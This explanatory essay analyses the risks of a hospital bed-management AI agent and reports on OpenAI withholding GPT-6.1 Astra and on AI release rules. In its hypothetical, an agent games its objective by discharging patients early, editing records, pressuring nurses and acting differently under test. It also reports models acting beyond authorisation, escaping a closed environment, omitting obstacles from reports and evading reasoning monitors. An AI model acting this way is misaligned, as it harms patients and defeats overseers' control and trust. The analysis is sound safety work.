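Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives reason to worry most about patients' safety after discharge, because a patient sent home too early could die, and because keeping patients longer for their safety takes up beds the agent could use to shorten waits. If one early discharge spares another patient an eight-hour wait, the agent's score improves by eight hours and is not reduced for the risk to the patient sent home.

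The analysis should also cover foreseeable misuse, such as a manager telling the agent to clear a ward before an inspection. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Even with a better objective, the agent can learn a false rule from past records. Suppose the supplier adds a heavy penalty for every patient who returns within a week, but the records come from years when doctors sent frail patients home early only if a relative could look after them. If the records do not mention relatives, the agent may learn that frail patients do well at home. The pneumonia models learned the asthma rule in the same way, and the remedy is again to ask what doctors did that the records leave out. The supplier can then give the agent pairs of cases that differ in one fact, such as whether the patient lives alone. If the agent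 always proposes the same thing for both cases in a pair, it is ignoring that fact.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would judge the agent's reasoning as well as its answers. They count a right answer based on unsound reasoning as a failure, and a system that detects that it lacks information and refers the case to a person as a success. By this standard, the agent fails if it keeps a patient in hospital because it misread her age, even if she did need to stay. This strict standard exposes errors that have so far been harmless only by luck. Its weakness, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

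### What the agent can do, and to whom

The bed agent can act through its permissions and through whatever it can get people to do. If it can edit the field that marks a patient as medically fit to leave, it could free a bed by changing that field. It could also free one by messaging a reluctant nurse repeatedly until she gives in.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of test for such behaviour. A *capability evaluation* measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as deceive people or break into computers. An *alignment evaluation* measures whether it tends to use such abilities harmfully. For the bed agent, a capability evaluation would test whether it can change the field and write a message that persuades a nurse. An alignment evaluation would place it in a simulated hospital with no free beds and record whether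 it does either without being told to.

Shevlane and colleagues recommend treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. They meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, far beyond what a bed agent could cause, but evaluating both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do is useful at any scale. Whether the agent is inclined to edit the record matters little if it can't, but if it can, the hospitals need strong evidence that it won't, or they must remove the permission. The agent also needs ordinary accuracy tests, because Shevlane and colleagues left out harm from incompetence, which is a large part of the risk in a hospital.

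Taking the permission away is usually easier than proving that the agent will never misuse it. Pan and colleagues advise describing an agent's duties as carefully as a junior employee's, while restricting its access as if nobody trusted it. Ziosi and colleagues find that many developers' safety frameworks concentrate on what models can do and pay less attention to how people connect and configure them. These choices matter in the bed agent's case because the same model is far less dangerous if it can only read the records.

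Nurses and bed managers use the agent, but most of the people it can harm never do. They include the patients it sends home, a daughter who has to take leave to nurse her father, and the staff of a neighbouring hospital where he later arrives as an emergency. Ziosi and colleagues cite a standard whose list of stakeholders for self-driving cars includes pedestrians, parking enforcers and disability advocates. They also report that organisations make little use of methods for involving the people affected. A simple method here would be to ask district nurses which patients tend to have nobody at home.

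An average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 5 of the day's 1,000 decisions are unsafe, a rate of 0.5%. If all five concern the 100 patients who live alone, the rate for those patients is 5%.

### From hazard to harm

The main hazard is a patient at home who still needs hospital care. She is harmed if she gets worse and nobody notices in time. Safety engineers have several methods for tracing the causes and consequences of such a hazard, and they find different things with each.

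*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) as a bottom-up method. Analysts take each component of a system, list the ways it can fail and predict the effects. They commonly score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to set priorities. A delay in delivering blood results to the bed agent might score 9 × 3 × 8 = 216, and a misprinted bed label 3 × 8 × 2 = 48, so the hospitals would deal with the delay first.

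Multiplying the scores can be misleading, because a rare fault that kills (10 × 2 × 3) and a common one that merely annoys (3 × 5 × 4) both get 60. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) describes how machine learning can calculate the scores less subjectively, but notes that such tools work poorly when failure data are scarce, as they often are for a new system.

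FMEA easily finds the late blood result. It is much worse at finding an agent that discharges people early to shorten waits, because every component is working as built. Pan and colleagues describe a similar case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, its language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. They therefore extend FMEA beyond components to cover an agent's cycle of observing and acting, how it behaves towards people and rules, and the network of agents and organisations around it.

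In a *bow-tie analysis*, analysts draw a diagram with one undesired event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and the barriers in between. For an unsafe discharge, the causes might be a missing blood result or an agent that overrates a patient's recovery. A rule against discharging anyone whose results are outstanding would block the first cause, and the nurse's confirmation might block either. The consequences might be that the patient gets worse, returns as an emergency or dies, and a phone call the next morning could prevent the worst of these. More detailed diagrams also show what could disable each barrier, such as a night with too few nurses.

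Koessler and Schuett recommend the bow-tie as a simple place to start, but warn that it treats causes as a straight chain. The diagram therefore has no way to show a loop that the bed agent could set off. Patients who go home too soon come back as emergencies, which lengthens the waits and gives the agent more to gain from early discharges.

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) can deal with such loops. Its users treat accidents as failures of control, which may occur even when no component breaks. Koessler and Schuett describe the steps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They turn each hazard into a constraint by inverting it, so that "a patient who needs hospital care is at home" becomes "no patient who needs hospital care goes home". They then draw a map of who controls what, with the instructions that pass down and the information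 that comes back, and look for control actions that could be unsafe. For the bed agent, the search might produce these:

| How a control action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The agent does not cancel a discharge when a worrying blood result arrives |
| The circumstances make it unsafe | The agent proposes sending home a patient who cannot yet walk to the bathroom |
| It comes too early or too late | The agent assigns a bed before the last patient has left it |
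| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent gives up looking for a bed with a heart monitor after an hour |

Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe action might happen. A nurse may confirm a discharge because she believes the agent has checked the latest blood results, while the agent's developers assumed she would check them. Both did their jobs as they understood them, so FMEA would probably miss the problem.

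STPA takes a long time to learn and apply, and it has no standard procedure. Its inventors claim that it finds more causes of accidents than other methods, but Koessler and Schuett report that it may only find different ones. They suggest using it to investigate further the complex problems that a bow-tie analysis has revealed. It has an advantage for learning systems because it can identify hazards even when no part is faulty. But analysts still have to imagine the unsafe actions, and a capable agent may find one that is not in their table.

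### How likely and how severe

*Probabilistic risk assessment* puts numbers on these paths. According to Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, it gained prominence in the Apollo space programme. Nuclear engineers use it to calculate the probability of each sequence of events that could damage a reactor's core. For the bed agent, one such calculation is:

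deaths a year = decisions a year × share that are unsafe × share of those that staff miss × share of those patients who die

The second number has to come from a test. Suppose the supplier tries the agent on 600 past cases, and senior doctors find no unsafe decisions. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^600, which is about 5% for p = 0.5%. At any higher failure rate, at least 95% of such tests would contain a failure, so the test rules out rates above 0.5% with 95% confidence. For n cases without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, which here gives 3/600 = 0.5%.

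At 1,000 decisions a day, a failure rate of 0.5% means 5 unsafe discharges a day, or 1,825 a year, before any staff checks. The table shows how many would go ahead at different catch rates, and how many deaths would follow if 2% of those discharged unsafely died. The 2% figure is invented for the example.

| Share of unsafe discharges that staff catch | Number a year that go ahead | Deaths a year |
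|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 180 | 4 |
| 75% | about 460 | 9 |
| 60%, when staff are busy | 730 | 15 |

These numbers assume the highest failure rate consistent with the clean test. The true rate may be lower, or even zero. The hospitals have to decide whether to proceed, and they have to do so without knowing the true rate. A larger test would help, but 3,000 clean cases would only lower the upper limit to one unsafe decision a day. Lowering it to one a year would take about 1.1 million clean cases, which is three years' worth of decisions.

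The limit is also looser for small groups. If 60 of the 600 patients lived alone, the test only rules out failure rates above 3/60, or 5%, for people like them. The agent could make all its mistakes with those patients and still pass.

Whether the risk is acceptable depends partly on how people express it. With a 90% catch rate, each decision carries a risk of death of 0.5% × 10% × 2%, or one in 100,000, which most patients would probably accept. Across all decisions, the same risk amounts to about four deaths a year. Established industries decide in advance how to measure risk and how much to allow. Ziosi and colleagues report that American aviation allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.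 Developers of advanced AI mostly use capability thresholds instead, which trigger safeguards when a model can do certain things. Such thresholds are easier to test, but they don't set a limit on acceptable harm.

The hospitals must also consider what happens without the agent, because long waits kill people too. If shorter waits would save ten lives a year and the agent's failure rate is at its limit, the agent does more good than harm at a catch rate of 90%, but more harm than good at 60%. Doctors working alone also send some patients home too early. If they do so in 0.4% of cases, a test that only rules out rates above 0.5% cannot show whether the agent is safer. Even if the agent saves lives overall, safety engineers would expect the hospitals to reduce the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

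### Barriers that fail together

The decision therefore depends on how well the barriers work. According to Ziosi and colleagues, safety engineers prefer a design that removes the hazard, then guards, then warnings and instructions. Guards can break, and people may not follow instructions. The hospitals could remove part of the hazard by keeping the bed agent out of decisions about patients who live alone. The nurse's confirmation is a guard, and asking staff by memo to be careful is an instruction.

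Adding barriers helps less than expected if they share a weakness. Suppose the hospitals add a second AI model that reviews each proposal, and that the reviewer and the nurse each catch 90% of unsafe discharges. If they fail independently, only 1% get past both, or about 18 a year. But both read the same record, so a blood result missing from it can lead both to miss the same unsafe discharge. If the nurse misses half of the cases the reviewer misses, 5% get past both, or about 90 a year.

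If the reviewer uses the same model as the agent, it may share the agent's blind spots. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates underestimates the chance that they all fail. A nurse may also look less carefully once she knows a machine has already checked the case.

The analysts should therefore look for single events that could defeat several barriers at once. In a flu epidemic, the wards fill up and the agent gains more from each early discharge. Nurses fall ill, and those who remain have less time for checks. The agent may then make more unsafe proposals just as the share that nurses catch drops towards 60%, compared with the 90% that a trial in a quiet month would have measured.

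For most AI systems, nobody yet knows how reliable the barriers are. Ziosi and colleagues note that many of these barriers are recent, and some have never been in sustained use. They add that monitoring mainly detects problems and does not itself reduce risk.

### Numbers for harms without precedent

The bed agent's everyday mistakes have precedents, since hospitals have always sent some patients home too early. But it could also cause unprecedented harm, for example if a faulty update made it empty wards in every hospital on the same night. Nobody has data on how often such an event would happen, and experts disagree about whether to assign it a probability.

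Wisakanto and colleagues favour numerical estimates with wide ranges. The analysts would put the probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, rather than at exactly 0.03%, and record the evidence and assumptions behind the estimate. If the event would kill 200 people, the expected loss is between 0.02 and 0.2 deaths a year. Everyday mistakes may cause 4 to 15 deaths a year, so the managers would fund the nurses' checks first. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that current methods often leave such assumptions unstated, so nobody can check them.

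They also admit that the method is harder to apply to learning systems. Engineers can calculate the reliability of a power network from the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers, but an AI model does not divide into parts like these. It may also fail in ways that nobody has included in a diagram. For example, the bed agent might discover that it can free beds by booking patients in for scans at another hospital.

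Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk figures can make uncertain estimates look precise, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. This problem remains when the figures come from experts. Koessler and Schuett recommend the *Delphi technique*, in which experts make estimates separately, read each other's reasons without knowing who gave them, and then revise their estimates. But they caution that forecasting is especially hard for unprecedented events. In the one long-term study they found, predictions were correct for 14 of 18 scenarios over 30 years, but the study concerned the future of the mental health profession in the United States, so it is weak evidence about forecasting AI disasters.

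The ward-emptying example shows how much can depend on the estimate. If the upper figure is too low by a factor of 100, the expected loss is 20 deaths a year and the managers' priorities were wrong. They have no evidence that rules out an error of that size. An expected loss of 0.2 deaths a year also doesn't show that 200 people would die in one night.

Bands are still useful when the decision would be the same across the whole band and well beyond it. They also show when a decision depends on a single guess, which managers should know before deciding. But they are misleading if someone reduces them to one figure and checks it against a limit. Sometimes the hospitals don't need the estimate. A cap on discharges per hour would cost little and would stop the agent from emptying the wards, however likely that was. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* lists several strategies of this kind, such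 as making a system stronger than necessary, designing it to fail safely, and dividing it into compartments so that damage cannot spread.

### How strong the evidence is

The 0.5% limit holds only if the 600 cases are independent and come from the same mix of patients that the agent will meet in use. Cases that all come from one ward may reflect the habits of a few doctors, which makes the test weaker than one with 600 independent cases. Distribution shift can invalidate the limit altogether. Cases from a mild May, for example, set no limit on the failure rate in a January epidemic. Changing the system after the test also invalidates the limit, because the agent in use is then not the one the supplier tested. The limit also fails if the agent behaves differently under test, because its test decisions are then not a fair sample of those it will make on the wards.

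A test can become less reliable when it is reused after retraining. Suppose the agent fails two of the 600 cases, and the supplier retrains it and runs the same cases again. A clean result is then weak evidence that the problem is fixed, because the agent may have learned those particular cases. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers and auditors keep some evaluations private and separate from anything used in training.

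They also recommend testing a model in as many settings as possible and designing some of them to provoke failure. For the bed agent, one such setting might combine a full hospital, an impatient manager and a missing blood result. Designed cases find faults better than ordinary ones, but the 3/n rule does not apply to them because they are not a random sample of normal days. The hospitals need both kinds of test and should report the results separately.

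Even a careful search can miss some failures. Ziosi and colleagues report that small differences in wording can change a model's results, that testers may give a model less computing time or poorer tools than later users will, and that deliberate attempts to provoke failures regularly miss some that appear after deployment. Reports of past incidents can suggest failures to look for, but they are poor evidence of how often failures happen. Pan and colleagues note that these reports seldom include data on how much people used the system. Without that information, an analyst can't tell whether ten unsafe discharges came from a thousand decisions or ten million.

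A safety case brings the evidence together by breaking a general claim down into smaller ones and explaining why the evidence supports each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice back to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The hospitals' general claim might be that the agent is safe enough to propose discharges as long as a nurse confirms them. This requires that the agent rarely proposes an unsafe discharge, that nurses catch most of the unsafe proposals, and that somebody will notice if either gets worse. The 600 cases support only the first of these claims, and only with an argument that they resemble the coming winter's patients. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for AI safety cases for attaching evidence directly to a claim without this kind of argument.

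Their main complaint is that AI developers tend to wait until a system is finished to argue that it is safe, and then rely on tests having found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in tests. The 3/n rule supports their argument, since showing by testing alone that an aircraft meets the limit of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours of flawless flight.

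AI developers are in a harder position than aircraft engineers, though, because their design decisions do not determine what a model learns. The strongest arguments in the hospitals' safety case would therefore be about the controls around the agent, such as its permissions and the cap on discharges.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to safety cases themselves. He thinks they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence from the start of development, but they accept the danger of "paper safety", where a document merely approves what somebody has already decided.

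Ziosi and colleagues raise the more basic doubt that safety cases, originally a tool for mature technology, lose value when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. Safety cases also cannot rule out unknown risks. This doubt is much less serious for the bed agent, which has one job and few permissions, than for a general-purpose model, which has countless uses. A safety case may support using such a model for one task in one setting, but it can hardly show that the model is safe in general.

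### Changes after release

Evidence that a system is reliable may no longer hold when the model, its data or its tools change, as Pan and colleagues emphasise. In the hospitals, the supplier may replace the underlying model, or a new laboratory system may deliver blood results in a different format. The analysis should list which of these changes require a new test.

An agent that learns from use can also change without anyone deciding that it should. If the bed agent treats every discharge a nurse confirms as correct, then when a busy nurse confirms an unsafe one without looking, the agent learns to propose more like it. If it measures success by how few patients return, it counts patients who die at home or go to a different hospital as successes.

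The staff's behaviour changes too. After months of sensible proposals from the agent, nurses may come to trust it and check its work less. If they catch 60% of unsafe discharges instead of 90%, four times as many go ahead, even though the agent hasn't changed.

Pan and colleagues would treat each lasting change that a system makes to itself like a repair to a machine, giving it a version number and running fresh tests. Shevlane and colleagues want developers to evaluate any update that could increase risk before launching it, and to repeat the whole assessment after large changes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to AI, proposes the constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's capabilities and autonomy. If an update makes the bed agent more persuasive, the hospitals should reconsider whether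 it may message nurses directly, even if its earlier messages caused no trouble.

The analysis also has to compare each version with a fixed limit as well as with the previous version. If the hospitals accept every update that is no more than 10% riskier than the last, five updates can raise the risk by 61%. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" effect across the industry, where developers compare their models with their own earlier models or those of competitors.

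### Conditions for stopping

The analysis should end with a list of conditions under which the hospitals will stop using the agent. The hospitals should write this list before launch, when nobody yet depends on the agent. Shevlane and colleagues want developers to keep reviewing a deployment and to be ready to restrict or end it at any time.

Some conditions for stopping the agent can be single events. If it edits a record to make a patient look fit to leave, the hospitals should stop it at once, because the argument for its safety assumed that it would not do this. Other conditions are statistical and take time to detect. Suppose that before the agent was deployed, 30 patients a day came back as emergencies within three days of leaving. This number typically varies by five or six a day by chance. If the agent adds five a day, no single day will look unusual. The excess takes about eleven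 days to reach three standard deviations, a common threshold for an alarm, and by then about 54 patients have gone home too early. Starting in just one of ten similar hospitals would not reduce that number, because the same signal would take about 108 days to appear.

The hospitals therefore also need faster signals. They could count how often nurses reject the agent's proposals, or have a doctor review a random sample of discharges each evening. They also have to name somebody who can switch the agent off at any hour without asking a manager.

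Switching the agent off has its own risks. If forty patients are waiting, staff have to find beds for them by hand. If nobody has done that for a year, switching the agent off may be more dangerous that night than leaving it on. The hospitals can keep staff in practice by working without the agent one day a month, which would also give them up-to-date figures on whether it does the job better than people do.

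## Who decides on release, with the case of GPT-6.1 Astra

Analysis before deployment protects people only if somebody acts on a bad result. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model, because of the results of its own tests. It had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October.

### What OpenAI found, and what it withheld

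The firmest account comes from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes her statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", and it also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. Jain gave an interview to the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports her saying that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not identify.

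Other details are harder to trace. Several outlets wrote that the model was more deceptive than earlier ones. Jain's statement, as AFP quotes it, does not use that word, though Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, attributes the finding to her. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this could be unsafe. Free Press Journal credits this only to "other reports". None of these accounts gives a failure rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model was slightly or much worse.

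The model had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is done. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes Jain as saying that developers have to balance this against staying within scope. If an employee asks for an updated sales report and the agent lacks permission to open one of the files, a lazy agent stops, while a persistent one may look for a colleague's password. Training that rewards only finished reports favours the persistent agent. OpenAI said it would investigate what had caused the decline.

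How bad it is for a model to be "worse than its predecessor" depends on how the predecessor behaved, and tests of GPT-6 Astra disagree. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. That result alone would suggest the problem was solved, but GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in UK AISI's simulations. With OpenAI's standard safeguards off, it completed an attack on outsiders in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

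The decision changed little for customers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, a model for everyday work, stayed on sale. OpenAI also kept refining the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra. ITPro notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the withheld version internally, although most of the year's incidents happened in internal tests. Refusing to sell a model does not protect people it can reach from inside the company. OpenAI had begun to address this with GPT-6 Astra, when it introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

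### What has happened since

In late September, OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models, after an agent reached the internet from a supposedly closed environment. The company resumed training on 1 October and barred internet access during it, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. It had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI set agents to attack these connections, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one.

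On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's summary of its safety tests, in which the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

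The blogger thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is falling behind, because he expects the challenge to grow and evaluations to become more misleading. Gray Swan's later test is more encouraging, since GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate reported. But the summary compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not with the version OpenAI withheld, so it does not show how far OpenAI corrected the faults or whether OpenAI applied the same standard both times.

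### Who must make the analysis, and who can refuse a release

Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks a private company should not make it. The main rules in the European Union and the United States still leave it largely to the developer to decide whether to release a general-purpose model. The table sets out what those rules require.

| Rule | What is analysed, and by whom | When | What can follow from a bad result |
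|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Risks of a high-risk system to health, safety and rights, by its provider | Before sale and throughout use, once the duties apply | The provider must reduce the risk to an acceptable level; authorities can order the system off the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Large-scale risks of the most capable general models, by the developer | During development and after release | The European Commission can fine the developer and have the model restricted or withdrawn |
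| EU Code of Practice | The same risks, by the developer and usually outside evaluators | Before release, with later updates | A signatory must reduce an unacceptable risk before going ahead |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risks of the most powerful models, by the developer | From 1 January 2027 | The state can fine a developer that breaks its duties |
| White House accord | Companies' internal controls, by the companies and an outside auditor | Since September 2026 | Nothing that a court can enforce |
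| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Dangerous capabilities, by OpenAI | Before release, and earlier for the most dangerous models | OpenAI must add safeguards |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Catastrophic risks, by Anthropic | In periodic Risk Reports | Anthropic decides whether to continue |

Article 9 covers AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and emergency triage, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse and to test their systems against metrics set in advance. Providers assess most of these systems themselves, though many medical devices need an outside body's approval. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until the relevant date, a supplier could sell the hospitals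 a bed agent without an Article 9 analysis, though other laws on medical products might still apply.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test such models, including by trying to provoke failures, and must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

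The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They then report their analysis to the Commission's AI Office. The Code therefore goes further than Article 55 by tying release to a risk limit, but the developer proposes the limit and judges whether the model meets it.

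In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act focus on the developers of the most powerful models. New York's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but they don't need the state's approval to release a model.

OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, NPR reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). At that meeting, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The federal agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA issued guidance on 16 October 2026, but it also gives them no power to refuse a release.

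A company's own framework can be stricter than the law, but the company can change it. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its policy, effective 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI's framework relies on capability thresholds, which would not have been enough to block the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with extra safeguards even though it reached "Critical", the framework's highest level for cyberattacks. Jain's reasons for withholding the update concerned the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities. Outsiders can check such a decision only if the company publishes both its standard for release and the results.

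### The comparison with medicines

Critics who want an outsider to decide on release often point to medicines. A company tests a new medicine on a few people, then on larger groups, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. It sends the results to a regulator, such as the FDA, which can examine the data and refuse approval. Here too, the company does most of the analysis, but it can't sell the medicine until it has shown the regulator that the benefits outweigh the risks.

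Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, has argued that a company post on safety favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took a position closer to that of medicine regulators. He said the company must be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling when it is not confident enough in safety (The Straits Times, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*).

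The burden of proof matters most when test results are inconclusive. The bed agent's clean test on 600 cases was consistent with anything from no deaths a year to about 15. With that result, the hospitals wait for more evidence if the supplier has to show that the agent is safe, but go ahead if a critic has to show that it is dangerous.

The comparison with medicines fails when a product keeps changing. A medicine's formula stays the same after approval unless the regulator agrees to a change. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and had revised its system card, the document that reports its safety tests, by the end of the month (OpenAI, 2026). The revisions corrected results from a misconfigured health evaluation, updated some alignment tests, and added information on two related models and on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Another system card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and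 GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covered an update to the related models on 7 October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The FDA's standard review of a new medicine takes about ten months, so a review of GPT-6 Astra at that pace would have finished long after OpenAI had replaced it.

The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices submit a plan that describes future changes and how they will test each one. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. This suits a device with one task, whose maker can say what will change. Such a plan is much harder to write for a general-purpose model, because its developer may not know what the next version will be able to do.

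AI agents can affect people outside the company before release, unlike a medicine, which does nothing until somebody takes it. According to AFP, OpenAI's agents inappropriately accessed American government websites and an Australian health statistics portal. Regulators would therefore need to set conditions for internal tests as well as for release. They would also need to review large updates after release. The burden of proof and the regulator's access to the data are the parts of medicine regulation that apply best to AI.

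### Self-assessment, competition and delay

A developer that decides whether to release its own model has money at stake. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision shows that a company can still refuse a release, but outsiders rarely learn when a company decides to release a borderline model. An outside auditor can check whether the company followed its own rules. Embedded evaluators can do more, because they work inside the company and can examine models and records before release. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to accepting them, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

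Some evidence suggests that outsiders find what developers miss. NDTV reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. UK AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra also contradicted the reassuring results of OpenAI's own test. But outsiders depend on the company for access, and sometimes for permission to publish, as METR did with its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. They cannot refuse a release, so they can only warn. Outside testers can also put strangers at risk, as UK AISI did in July.

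Another objection is that a careful developer loses customers to a careless one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes fierce competition between OpenAI and Anthropic for business customers, and notes that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Anthropic has similarly defended its weaker pledge by arguing that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development.

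A rule that binds every developer removes much of this disadvantage. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, argued that agreed limits on how far models can escape monitoring would avoid "races to the bottom", according to The Stack. A voluntary accord works poorly because a signatory can break it and gain the advantage without legal penalty. A national law does not bind foreign rivals, which is why both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for wider coordination. The disadvantage can also be smaller than developers fear. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and released its replacement on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after the planned release.

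Delaying a release also delays its benefits, and in medicine people can die as a result. Suppose the bed agent would save ten lives a year by shortening waits. If it is safe, a month of extra testing means about 0.83 more deaths. If it is as dangerous as the earlier figures allow, it causes 15 deaths a year and saves ten lives, a net loss of five. Assume that the extra month would certainly reveal the danger, which would otherwise go unnoticed for a year. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance that the agent is this dangerous exceeds one in seven. At that chance, the expected loss avoided (1/7 × 5) equals the expected benefit forgone (6/7 × 0.83). If the test might miss the danger, the chance would have to be higher to justify the wait. This is a reason to choose tests that could change the decision, and not to delay every release by the same period.

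The last common objection is that these duties favour large firms, which can spread the cost over more sales. A $1 million analysis takes 0.01% of annual revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% at one that earns $10 million. Lawmakers have partly answered this by exempting smaller developers. Whether Article 55 applies depends mainly on computing power, and New York's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

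Such exemptions also carry a risk, because a small supplier can build a dangerous agent on a large company's model. The large company cannot analyse permissions if it does not know that the supplier will grant them. Article 9 would apply to a small supplier of a high-risk system, but not before December 2027. Until then, the hospitals may have to demand the analysis themselves and refuse to buy the agent without it.
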